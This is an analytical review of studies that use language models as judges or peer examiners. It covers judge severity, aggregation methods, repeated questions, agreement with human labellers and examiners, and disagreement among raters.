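Claude gave full marks to only 41% or 42% of each model's answers, while the other examiners gave them to between 92% and 100%. Each model's average comes from the other three examiners, so only Claude's average excludes Claude's low figures. As a result, Claude's average is almost 20 points higher than any other model's. Without Claude's marks, the averages would be 98.5 for Vicuna, 98.0 for Claude, 97.5 for ChatGPT and 95.5 for Bard.

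Bai and colleagues attribute the low marks Claude gave to its strictness, especially about coherence. That is plausible, but Claude may also have asked harder questions. No other model marked the answers to Claude's questions, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

After rescaling, all four models are within two points of one another. Vicuna comes second, but ChatGPT would have come second if Claude had given full marks to 41 of Vicuna's answers instead of 42.

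The paper nevertheless ranks Vicuna last overall, behind Claude, ChatGPT and Bard. This ranking presumably comes from a separate set of pairwise comparisons, a method that had also separated the strong models better in the main exam. Claude, ChatGPT and Bard made the comparisons. Bai and colleagues excluded Vicuna as a judge because its verdicts were inconsistent when they reversed the order of the answers, although they kept its marks in the table. The overall ranking matched Chatbot Arena's at the time, which is encouraging but weak evidence because there are only 24 ways to rank four models.

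### Harsh and lenient judges

The problem with Claude's marks can arise in any peer exam where models don't mark themselves. Each model's score leaves out a different judge, and the harshest judge gains the most because it avoids its own low marks. Later designs have tried several ways to correct this.

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had each of 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark the answers to every question. The paper first appeared in February 2026 as PeerRank. Each model wrote 35 questions, 420 in total, on factual knowledge, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Every model then answered all the questions in up to 200 words each, using web search results only for current events.

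Each model then marked the answers from 1 to 10, without web access. For the main ranking, the answers were shown in random order and without the models' names. Margalit and colleagues repeated the marking with a fixed order and visible names, to measure the effect of each. They also collected the marks that models gave their own answers but left them out of the ranking, so each of the 5,040 answers had 11 peer marks, for a total of 55,440.

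The judges agreed only moderately, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.609 between two judges' marks across the 66 possible pairs. They also differed in severity, with higher-ranked models tending to give lower marks (a correlation of −0.685). The design causes a small part of this tendency, because the best model never marks its own answers, which are the best ones.

But the judges' severity hardly affected the ranking. Margalit and colleagues corrected for it first by putting every judge's marks on a common scale, then by estimating each judge's harshness and adjusting for it. No model moved more than two places under either method, and the top five stayed in the same order. A harsh judge lowers the scores of all the other models about equally. Its harshness still doesn't lower its own score, but with 12 models its marks make up only one in eleven of those each rival receives, compared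 with one in three for Claude's.

The method of combining the marks mattered more. Margalit and colleagues also turned the marks into wins and losses and used them to calculate Elo ratings, which are used in chess. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.755 with the ranking by average mark. Some of the difference may come from the order in which the program processed the games, which affects Elo ratings.

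*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) kept differences in judges' severity out of its mathematics scores by using ranks instead of marks. Its eight models, mostly from early 2025, included Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1. The models took turns setting a hard question and supplying a reference answer, and the other seven answered it. Every model then ranked all the answers except its own. The best answer earned six points, the next five, and so on, a method known as the Borda count. A harsh judge and a lenient one therefore hand out the same points. But the points don't measure absolute quality, so if all seven answers to a problem were wrong, the best of them would still earn six points.

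Guo and colleagues used marks out of 100 for programming, and differences in severity were again a problem. DeepSeek-R1 gave the other models an average of 61, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max gave about 80. DeepSeek-R1 finished third with a score of 77.9. Without the marks it gave, GPT-4.1 would overtake it and o1 would draw level.

In *AutoBench*, Loi, Muià and colleagues (2025) had 12 fairly small open models question and mark one another over 40 rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen model wrote a question, and the group rated its quality to decide whether to accept it. All 12 models then answered it and marked every answer, including their own, from 1 to 5. Each judge's marks counted in proportion to the average score its own answers had received so far.

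Loi and colleagues describe this weighting as giving more influence to reliable evaluators. But the weights reflect how well a model answers, not how well it marks. They also hardly differed in practice, so the system was close to a plain average. The models' final averages ran from 3.58 to 4.17, which gave the top model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, about 9.0% of the weight and the bottom one, Llama 3.2 1B, about 7.8%. Equal weights would have been 8.3%.

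The judges also seem to have marked too generously. Their instructions were to give at most 2 out of 5 to any answer with a factual error, and most of the questions were supposed to be very difficult. Yet Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 8% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, averaged 3.58, so the judges probably missed many errors. In mathematics, gpt-oss-20b (73% on MMLU-Pro) came below Gemma 7B (8%), but that comparison is based on only about four questions, because the 40 rounds were spread over ten subjects.

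### What the models ask

Peer exams were also meant to cover a wider range of tasks than a single examiner would. In Margalit and colleagues' exam, the gain was smaller than one might expect from the number of examiners. One author read all 420 questions and found only 346 distinct tasks.

Eleven questions each appeared word for word on the lists of two to six models. Another 36 groups of questions were paraphrases with the same answer. Six models posed the puzzle about five machines that take five minutes to make five widgets, and five models asked for the capital of Australia. The lists also included six versions of the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Redundancy was 38% in reasoning and 23% in factual knowledge, but only 8% in current events and 2% in creative tasks.

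All respondents answered the same questions, so the repetition doesn't favour any of them, but it gives the repeated puzzles extra weight and makes the error bars too narrow. It also weakens the case for using many examiners, at least for puzzles and facts, where the 12 models used largely the same ones.

Many of the questions are old. Margalit and colleagues compared the questions with three public benchmarks and found one exact copy ("What is the largest desert in the world?") and four looser matches, but this comparison could not detect questions that had appeared elsewhere. The widget and bat-and-ball puzzles, for example, come from a well-known psychology test and have circulated online for years, so the models had almost certainly seen them. Of the 77 current-events questions, only 35 had a definite answer that required a web search. Another 19 concerned events from 2023 or 2024, which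 the models' training data probably covered, and the other 23 were open-ended.

Guo and colleagues demanded more originality. In mathematics, each model had to pick one of the hardest problems it knew, identify the principle that made it hard, and build a new problem on that principle. They present one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's questions as an example of professional-level work. It defines a sequence in which the term *a*(*n*) is +1 if the digits of *n* in base 3 add up to an even number and −1 if they add up to an odd one. It then forms the series

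*F*(*s*) = *a*(1)/1^*s* + *a*(2)/2^*s* + *a*(3)/3^*s* + …

and asks for the value of *F*(0), which requires extending the function beyond the region where the series converges.

The question has a shortcut. Every power of 3 is odd, so the digits of *n* in base 3 add up to an even number exactly when *n* is even. The sequence is therefore −1, +1, −1, +1, …, and *F*(0) is −1/2, a textbook result. Gemini's reference answer doesn't use this shortcut and ends in an unevaluated infinite sum. That sum equals −1/2, so the reference answer is correct, but a judge that compared a plain "−1/2" with it could easily mark the better answer wrong.

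At least three people checked each question and reference answer in the study and found none that was unsolvable or inconsistent. This example passes, but the check evidently didn't establish that a question was as hard as it looked. Guo and colleagues also repeated the marking without reference answers, and the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

Their programming results suggest that a model can be good at answering questions and poor at setting hard ones, or the reverse.

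| Model | Its average score on others' questions | Others' average score on its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6 | 68.8 |
| o3-mini | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| o1 | 76.3 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 55.6 | 68.6 |

The other models scored highest on questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, the second-best respondent, and lowest on those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh. The difference in difficulty is larger than it appears in the table, because the models that answered Claude's questions were stronger on average than those that answered o3-mini's. Shashidhar and colleagues similarly found that o3-mini wrote valid but often routine questions.

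The evidence is thin. Each model set only five programming questions, one in each of five runs. Low scores can also result from an unclear question or an odd marking scheme, both written by the same model. The judges marked the programs by reading them, without running them, so some scores may be wrong. Even so, anyone choosing an examiner should not assume that the model with the best exam results will write the best exam.

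### Debates and committees

In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write opening questions in the eight categories of MT-Bench, such as writing, coding and role play. Two respondents then debated each question over three rounds, criticising each other's answers and asking follow-up questions. In one debate, Yi-34B miscounted the ways to arrange the letters of "LETTER". Claude 3 Haiku pointed out the mistakes and asked about "BANANA", which Yi also got wrong.

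Five judges then read the whole debate and voted for a winner. They were the five highest-ranked models at that point in the tournament, excluding the two respondents and other models from their families. Each judge first gave a verdict alone, then read the others' verdicts and could change its own.

A debate tests more than the ability to answer. In another case, both respondents solved a problem about an infinite series, and judges who saw only their answers called it a tie. Judges who read the debate preferred GPT-4 Turbo, which had explained the theory more fully. Their preference may reflect a real difference in understanding, but a debate also lets a model gain points for arguing well, a skill many users don't need.

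After the judges discussed their verdicts, the chance that two of them agreed rose from 53% to 64%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of better judgment, but judges that have read one another's verdicts are no longer independent, and they would also agree more often if they merely deferred to the majority.

The effect on the ranking is better evidence, though it is small. For nine models, the full procedure's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation fell to 0.88 without the discussion and 0.87 without the debates. With so few models, swapping two or three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking could produce differences of this size.

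Other evidence on pooling judges is mixed. When Loi and colleagues replaced the group with its strongest judge, gpt-oss-20b, the correlation with MMLU-Pro fell from 0.78 to 0.61. In Han and Kim's study of five judges, however, the majority vote had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, compared with 0.89 for each of the two best judges. Pooling would still have been safer for someone who didn't know which judge to trust, since the worst of the five ranked the models only slightly better than chance.

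### Comparisons with outside rankings

The main evidence for each of these exams is a comparison of its results with those of a benchmark already in use. The table shows Pearson correlations in the first row and Spearman correlations in the rest.

| Peer exam | Models | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues | 12 | TruthfulQA; GSM8K | 0.904; 0.873 |
| Guo and colleagues, mathematics | 8 | MATH500; AIME 2024; Chatbot Arena (maths) | 0.74; 0.71; 0.71 |
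| Guo and colleagues, programming | 8 | LiveCodeBench; HumanEval; Chatbot Arena (coding) | 0.93; 0.81; 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 15 | Chatbot Arena | 0.92 |
| Loi and colleagues | 12 | MMLU-Pro; GPQA | 0.78; 0.63 |

The figures in the first row come from two existing benchmarks rather than the models' own questions. Margalit and colleagues had the 12 models answer and mark 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 611 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then compared each model's average peer mark with its accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the marks that models gave themselves had a correlation of only 0.538 with accuracy, which supports leaving those marks out of the ranking. With just 12 models, a correlation of 0.904 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.7. Both benchmarks are old and public, so many of the answers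 may have been in the judges' training data, which would make the marking easier than usual.

Guo and colleagues' programming ranking is closer to the rankings from LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, which run code against tests, than to the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes. This suggests that their judges gave more weight to correctness than human voters do, although eight models are too few to be sure of this.

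They also argue that their mathematics ranking is stable, citing a "top-k consistency" of 70.7%, which they describe as the average overlap between lists of the top four models across five runs. Two random lists of four drawn from eight models would overlap by 50% on average, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. For first place alone, they report 43.3%, which may reflect how far individual judges' lists overlapped. It can't come from comparing five final rankings, because each of the ten possible pairs would either agree on first place or not, giving a multiple of 10%.

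On a 100-point scale, the models' scores had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points between runs, while neighbours in the ranking were often only about five points apart. One run of eight questions therefore isn't enough to rank similar models reliably. With the five runs combined, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks clearly first and Qwen2.5-Max clearly last.

Zhao and colleagues' result can be compared directly with that of MT-Bench, which had a correlation of 0.89 with Chatbot Arena for the same 15 models. However, their tournament depended partly on an existing benchmark, because it used MMLU scores to choose the first judges and pairings.

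Loi and colleagues' correlations depend heavily on two models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral Small, which score 73% and 67% on MMLU-Pro. None of the other ten scores above 44%. Among those ten, the correlation falls to about 0.6 with MMLU-Pro and 0.4 with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns of the same effect in research on search engines. A larger public run of AutoBench, with 33 models, correlated 87% with Chatbot Arena, but the same caution applies.

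### Why a correct ranking can hide wrong marks

The models' ranking could match an outside ranking perfectly even if many of the individual marks were wrong, because errors that affect every model's answers at the same rate can leave the order unchanged.

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) describes a similar pattern in mathematics. The judges' accuracy in choosing between two models' answers was often above 80%, and they consistently identified the better model overall. The paper recommends using judges to compare models but not relying on single verdicts, especially in law or health care.

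A very crude judge can also produce a good ranking. *Judging the Judges* tested a program that checks whether an answer contains the reference answer. Its agreement with people on single answers was low for that study, with a Scott's pi of 0.64, but its ranking of nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Before their discussion, Zhao and colleagues' judges agreed far less with one another, with an average kappa of 0.16 between two judges, but their votes still produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.88 with Chatbot Arena's.

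*LLMs Judging LLMs* identifies when an imperfect judge can still rank models correctly. If there are only two marks, such as right and wrong, it is enough for the judge to treat every model the same way. This is not enough with three or more marks. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3. Model X writes excellent answers 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, so it deserves an average of 2.2. Model Y always writes middling answers, so it deserves 2.0. A judge that marks excellent and bad answers correctly but gives half of all middling ones a 3 will wrongly put Y ahead, by 2.5 to 2.2, even though it has no bias towards either model. The peer exams that use marks have scales of 5, 10 or 100 points, so they can have this problem.

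Judges may also score some respondents more generously than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because they share some of those models' wrong answers.

Of these five peer exams, only the one by Margalit and colleagues tested the marking directly, by comparing individual marks with a reliable standard. The author who had checked the questions also marked 600 answers to 50 of them. Twelve answers could not be assessed because the question still contained an unfilled blank, "[a specified country or region]". Of the other 588, about 90% scored at least 7 out of 10. More than half of the weaker answers were wrong or incomplete about current events, and 11 of them accepted a false premise about a conference.

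For the 540 answers that Margalit and colleagues could match, the average peer mark had a Pearson correlation of 0.520 with the human mark. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.904 for TruthfulQA, which is a correlation between whole-model averages. Correlations are usually lower for single answers, and this one is probably lower still because the marks bunched at the top of the scale. One person's marks are also an imperfect standard. Still, 0.520 is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to know whether a particular answer is good.

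TruthfulQA and GSM8K have answer keys, so Margalit and colleagues could have run a stricter test by counting how often the judges gave high marks to wrong answers. They report only the correlations across models.

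## Judges compared with human votes and marks

Only one of those peer exams compared individual marks with a human marker's, whereas judge benchmarks are built around that comparison. The best-known example is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two answers was better. Norman and colleagues trace the practice of using model judges to this paper. Its models are long out of date, but researchers still use its votes and its ways of counting them.

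### The votes of 2023

The 80 MT-Bench questions fall into eight categories of ten: writing, role play, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude v1, LLaMA-13B, and two chatbots built on LLaMA (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B).

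Each of the 58 labellers voted on at least 20 questions and was paid about $35 an hour. Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from the first 30,000 on Chatbot Arena, where unpaid visitors asked their own questions. The table shows how often different evaluators gave the same verdict.

| Votes | Evaluators compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first part | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
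| MT-Bench, first part | Two people | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, first part | The human majority and a person | 81% | 90% |
| MT-Bench, second part | GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, second part | Two people | 67% | 82% |
| MT-Bench, second part | The human majority and a person | 83% | 91% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-3.5 and a voter | 54% | 83% |
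| Chatbot Arena | Claude v1 and a voter | 53% | 84% |

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than two people agreed with each other, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that it had reached the human level of agreement. But a judge can exceed that level just by siding with the majority, so the majority's agreement with individual labellers is a better standard. That agreement was 90% without ties and 81% with them, which Zheng and colleagues regard as the upper limit for any judge. GPT-4 was 5 points below the limit without ties and 15 points below it with them.

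When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said yes in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better, but it may also be a sign that GPT-4's arguments are persuasive. To separate the two, they would have needed to show some labellers an equally fluent argument for the other answer.

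### Ties and easy comparisons

Leaving out ties can hide much of the difference between judges. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with voters 11 percentage points more often than Claude v1 did when ties were included, but only 3 points more often when they were left out.

Claude had a strong position bias, so its verdict often changed when the two answers were swapped. Leaving out ties removed those comparisons, which left 1,475 for Claude and 1,944 for GPT-4, although both had judged practically the same votes. Multiplied by the agreement rates, these counts mean that GPT-4 picked the voter's winner about 1,690 times and Claude about 1,240 times, out of some 3,060 comparisons each. Someone who needs the judge to name a winner would notice that difference much more than the 3-point gap in agreement rates.

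Counting ties doesn't fully solve the problem, because a judge can match a voter's tie by accident. A voter usually records a tie because neither answer stood out, but Claude may record one only because it chose whichever answer came first both times. By the same arithmetic, Claude and the voters both recorded a tie in roughly 380 comparisons, compared with about 270 for GPT-4 and the voters.

Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in strength. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of comparisons between models of similar strength and on nearly 100% when one was much stronger. Many of the MT-Bench pairs were mismatched. LLaMA-13B, for example, won no more than about 15% of its comparisons in any category, so it was easy to judge GPT-4 the better of the two. The 85% average therefore depends partly on which six models took part, and the same judge would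 have scored lower on a set of closely matched models. People presumably also agree less with one another on such pairs, so the fall to 70% isn't in itself evidence that GPT-4 judged them badly.

### Newer judges on the same votes

Although judges have improved a great deal since 2023, they agree with the MT-Bench votes no more often. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine companies on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons. Without ties, agreement ranged from 79% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4's agreement was also 85% in 2023, although the two studies treat the judges' own ties slightly differently.

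Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, which uses correctness labels, they scored 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. The later models had evidently improved in some way that agreement with the MT-Bench votes did not measure.

The most likely reason is that strong judges have come close to the limit that human disagreement sets. Norman and colleagues also turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, which may have lowered some scores. The benchmark is now of little use for finding the best strong judge, because neighbours in the ranking differ by an average of 0.006 in kappa, while sampling error with 2,391 comparisons is around 0.015.

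Norman and colleagues also repeated the test three to five times with 16 of the judges to see whether they would give the same verdicts. Most did. Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased by position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen's choices split about 69% to 31%. Repeatability alone is not evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable.

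*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a wider gap between the two with models small enough to run on a personal computer. Nine people and two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times, and Llama gave the same score each time for 97% of answers and Qwen for 92%. But the Pearson correlation with the average human score was only 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen, and Llama's scores were 23 points too high on average.

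Those correlations probably understate the judges' ability. The respondent was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and if most of its answers were poor, there was little variation in quality for a judge to detect. The human scores also agreed unusually closely. The average correlation between any two of the nine people was 0.967, which is extremely high for independent marks on open questions. The result is a reason to be cautious about small judges, but it is poor evidence of how larger ones would perform.

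### Marking with an answer key or a mark scheme

People and models agree much better when both can see what a correct answer should contain. Han and colleagues tested their 54 judges in this way. Four models answered 1,994 questions from six collections, which covered material such as encyclopedia articles, technical support and company records. Three annotators and every judge then compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. To qualify, the annotators had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks. Their average kappa with one another was 0.801, far higher than any on MT-Bench.

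Han and colleagues describe their second test as a Turing test for judges. They grouped each judge with the three annotators and compared the judge's kappas with the annotators to the annotators' kappas with one another, measuring the difference in standard deviations of the human kappas. A judge within one standard deviation counted as "human-like", and one more than one standard deviation above counted as "super-consistent". Of the 54 judges, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so half passed.

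The labels "human-like" and "super-consistent" suggest a bigger difference than the scores show, because the annotators agreed with one another almost equally well, which made the standard deviation tiny. Mixtral 8x22B is "super-consistent" with a kappa of 0.813, only 0.012 above the human average. Bagel 34B received the same label with 0.804, while GPT-4.5 was labelled "human-like" with 0.806. The number of judges that pass also rises from 18 to 33 as the permitted distance grows from 0.5 to 1.96 standard deviations. The more reliable finding is that many judges, including fairly small ones, came within a few hundredths of the human average.

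Newer or more capable models did not do noticeably better. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation with the human marks, at 0.880, and the chat version of GPT-5 came 33rd with 0.809. When the judge has the answer key, knowledge matters less, and much of the remaining task is following a convention about how much credit to give an incomplete answer. A capable model that follows a different convention will agree less with the human marks.

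A much larger set of human marks comes from GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026), in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, collected 32,534 answers to 328 mock-exam questions in English language, mathematics, biology, chemistry and physics. About 15% of the answers included handwriting, which the models had to read from an image. Two qualified examiners independently marked every answer. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and one line of instructions, and they ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

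Fox and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa, a form of kappa for numerical marks, to measure agreement. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of two marks counts four times as much as a difference of one. In every subject, the best model agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other.

| Subject | Best model | Model and examiners | Two examiners | Ideal marker (estimate) |
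|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The last column helps to interpret that result. Suppose each examiner gives the right mark plus an error, and the two examiners' errors are independent. An ideal marker, who always gave the right mark, would then correlate with each examiner at the square root of the examiners' correlation with each other. Weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation when markers are equally severe, so in English, where the examiners' agreement with each other was 0.65, an ideal marker would score about √0.65, or 0.81. GPT-5.5 scored 0.75, which would place it closer to the right mark than a typical single examiner but short of the ideal. If the examiners share a bias, however, this calculation treats it as part of the right mark.

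Fox and colleagues mention several limits. The English result comes from only eight questions, and two examiners can't represent the whole profession. All three authors work for Medly AI, whose own mock exams supplied the answers. They also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results, which slightly overstates its performance, though the differences between models were small. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked English better than the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8. The models differed more clearly in how severely they marked essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest, and a school that used either with a fixed pass mark would fail more pupils.

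Pupils wrote these answers, so the study doesn't show how well the same models would mark answers from other models, which tend to be fluent even when they are wrong. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) includes a small test of this. Several models answered questions from Japan's national school assessment, and two people and GPT-4o marked the open answers. The models' accuracy under GPT-4o's marking correlated with their accuracy under human marking at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about zero in Japanese. There were few open questions, especially in Japanese, so the last figure may be mostly noise.

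Medicine shows a similar spread. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and clinical experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values came mostly from open-ended counselling and from texts that experts had scored on several qualities at once. Some of the high values came from summaries of clinical notes and the scoring of clinical skills, where a marker has more to check against.

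### When judges agree with one another

Researchers who can't afford human labels sometimes use several judges and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. The 2023 Chatbot Arena votes are a reason for caution. With ties excluded, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 agreed with each other 96% of the time but with voters only 83% and 84% of the time, so the two judges had something in common that the voters did not share.

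In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three leading models scored the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This produced 105,600 judgments. The judges identified the better models overall, but their scores for individual texts were much less trustworthy. The paper argues that the judges wrote sophisticated critiques but based their scores on surface features that all three detected.

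The main evidence is an experiment that gave the judges marking criteria for each task, which a model had written using knowledge of the subject. The judges' agreement then fell by 0.14 to 0.22. If they had already been assessing the substance, better criteria should have left their agreement unchanged or raised it.

With the new criteria, agreement among judges rose in fields with settled rules and fell in subjective ones. The paper argues that the criteria did not simply add confusion, because confusion would have lowered agreement everywhere. The pattern fits the paper's explanation that judges turned from surface to substance, but it also fits a simpler one, that detailed criteria give judges more to disagree about wherever taste is involved. Human marks on the same texts would help to decide between the two, since a judge that had turned to substance should move closer to careful human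 readers.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) is a small study in which three human annotators and three LLM judges scored models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two raters, was 0.41 for the judges. The annotators agreed far less on exact scores. The paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern common to models and could not replace the annotators. All six evaluators nevertheless ranked the study's three experimental settings in the same order.

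Agreement between judges and people also depends on the quality being rated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people and a group of judges rate 300 pieces of model behaviour on five traits. For single pieces, the correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Averaging by model improved agreement substantially, though it stayed poor for deference. A refusal to share an opinion is easy to see in a text, but deference depends on what the model would otherwise have said, which the judges and the people may have imagined differently. The researchers deliberately chose samples from across the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations, so the figures for ordinary samples would probably be lower.

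### Lawyers and safety researchers as the standard

Much professional work has no answer key, and votes from non-experts would be of little use in judging it. The outcome of a case is also a poor measure of a legal brief, because a lawyer can write a good brief and still lose when the facts are against the client. Researchers therefore have to rely on experts and decide what to ask them.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared two ways for lawyers to judge legal work, scoring it against a rubric (a detailed list of points to award or deduct) and choosing between two versions. They took 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey's private collection, such as making an indemnity clause more favourable to a client. Claude Opus 4.6 completed each task at three levels of quality, using a different prompt for each level. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and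 1,530 preferences. The researchers value the lawyers' time at about $48,500.

The ranking from preferences matched the intended order much more closely than the ranking from rubric scores, with average Spearman correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 across the tasks. Collecting the preferences also took less than half the time. Model judges showed the same pattern, so the advantage does not depend on human markers getting tired or careless with long lists.

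But a single preference matched the intended order only 67% of the time, while comparing two rubric scores did so 54% of the time. The high correlation came from combining about 50 preferences for each task. A benchmark that scored judges against one lawyer's vote per pair would therefore penalise a good judge on perhaps a third of the items.

The comparison also assumes that the intended order of quality is correct. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the method and found the differences realistic, but nobody independently confirmed that every "high" version was better than its "middle" one. Because the same model wrote all three versions, they may have contained many of the same points and differed mainly in organisation and judgment. A reader comparing two documents would notice such differences at once, but a rubric that awards marks for particular points would miss them.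 Yang and colleagues limit their claim to these rubrics and this way of creating differences in quality.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) test whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, an even less settled kind of judgment. They wanted to find out whether models could take over this part of research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions like those behind 93 real proposals. For each question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

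Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with members of the other pair, so this increase can't be due to people deferring to the colleague they had just talked to. Some of the early disagreements were trivial, with one person having misread the proposal, while others were about whether a technique would work.

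Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%. This estimate is probably too low because it takes each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher, so the two scores in a pair may come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

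The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate could plausibly be 10 points higher or lower, and the top score among many models may be partly luck, so even its lead over guessing is uncertain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the strongest models at other tasks. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Baig and colleagues warn that the small sample makes it hard to rank the models.

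The models may go wrong mostly when both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which the question was the same. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such cases models give too much weight to how directly a proposal addresses its question. That would lead them to prefer a proposal that keeps to the question over one that identifies a better problem. Eighteen pairs are too few to be confident of this.

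In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More time and a web search might help the models, but they might also change the experts' minds, in which case some of the labels would be wrong. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed, so TASTE can show that models don't share the experts' taste, but not whether that taste is good.

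### When raters disagree for good reasons

Some disagreement between raters is error, as when a researcher misreads a proposal, but some arises because more than one rating may be reasonable. Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in their work on testing judges.

Suppose 100 people compare two emails that decline an invitation, one warm and one brief, and 60 prefer the warm one. Perhaps all 100 think either email would do, and they chose on a whim. Or perhaps 60 care a lot about warmth and 40 care just as much about brevity. The votes are the same in both cases. A judge that picks the brief email disagrees with most voters in both, but in the first case it has made no mistake, and in the second it agrees with a large minority. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to ask people which verdicts they would accept, as well as which one they would choose.

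If a share *p* of people prefer the more popular answer, two people chosen at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability *p*. For the emails, that is 52% for two people and 60% for the judge. A judge that matched the split in human opinion, choosing the warm email 60% of the time, would also score 52%. A judge therefore gets a higher agreement score by always backing the majority, however narrow, than by reflecting how divided people are.

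The same formula explains the limit on MT-Bench, where two labellers agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties. If every comparison were equally divisive, *p* would have to be about 0.89, close to the 90% that Zheng and colleagues found for the human majority. In practice, labellers nearly all agree on some comparisons and split evenly on others. Every judge scores 50% on an even split, whichever answer it picks, so these items only add noise to a leaderboard.

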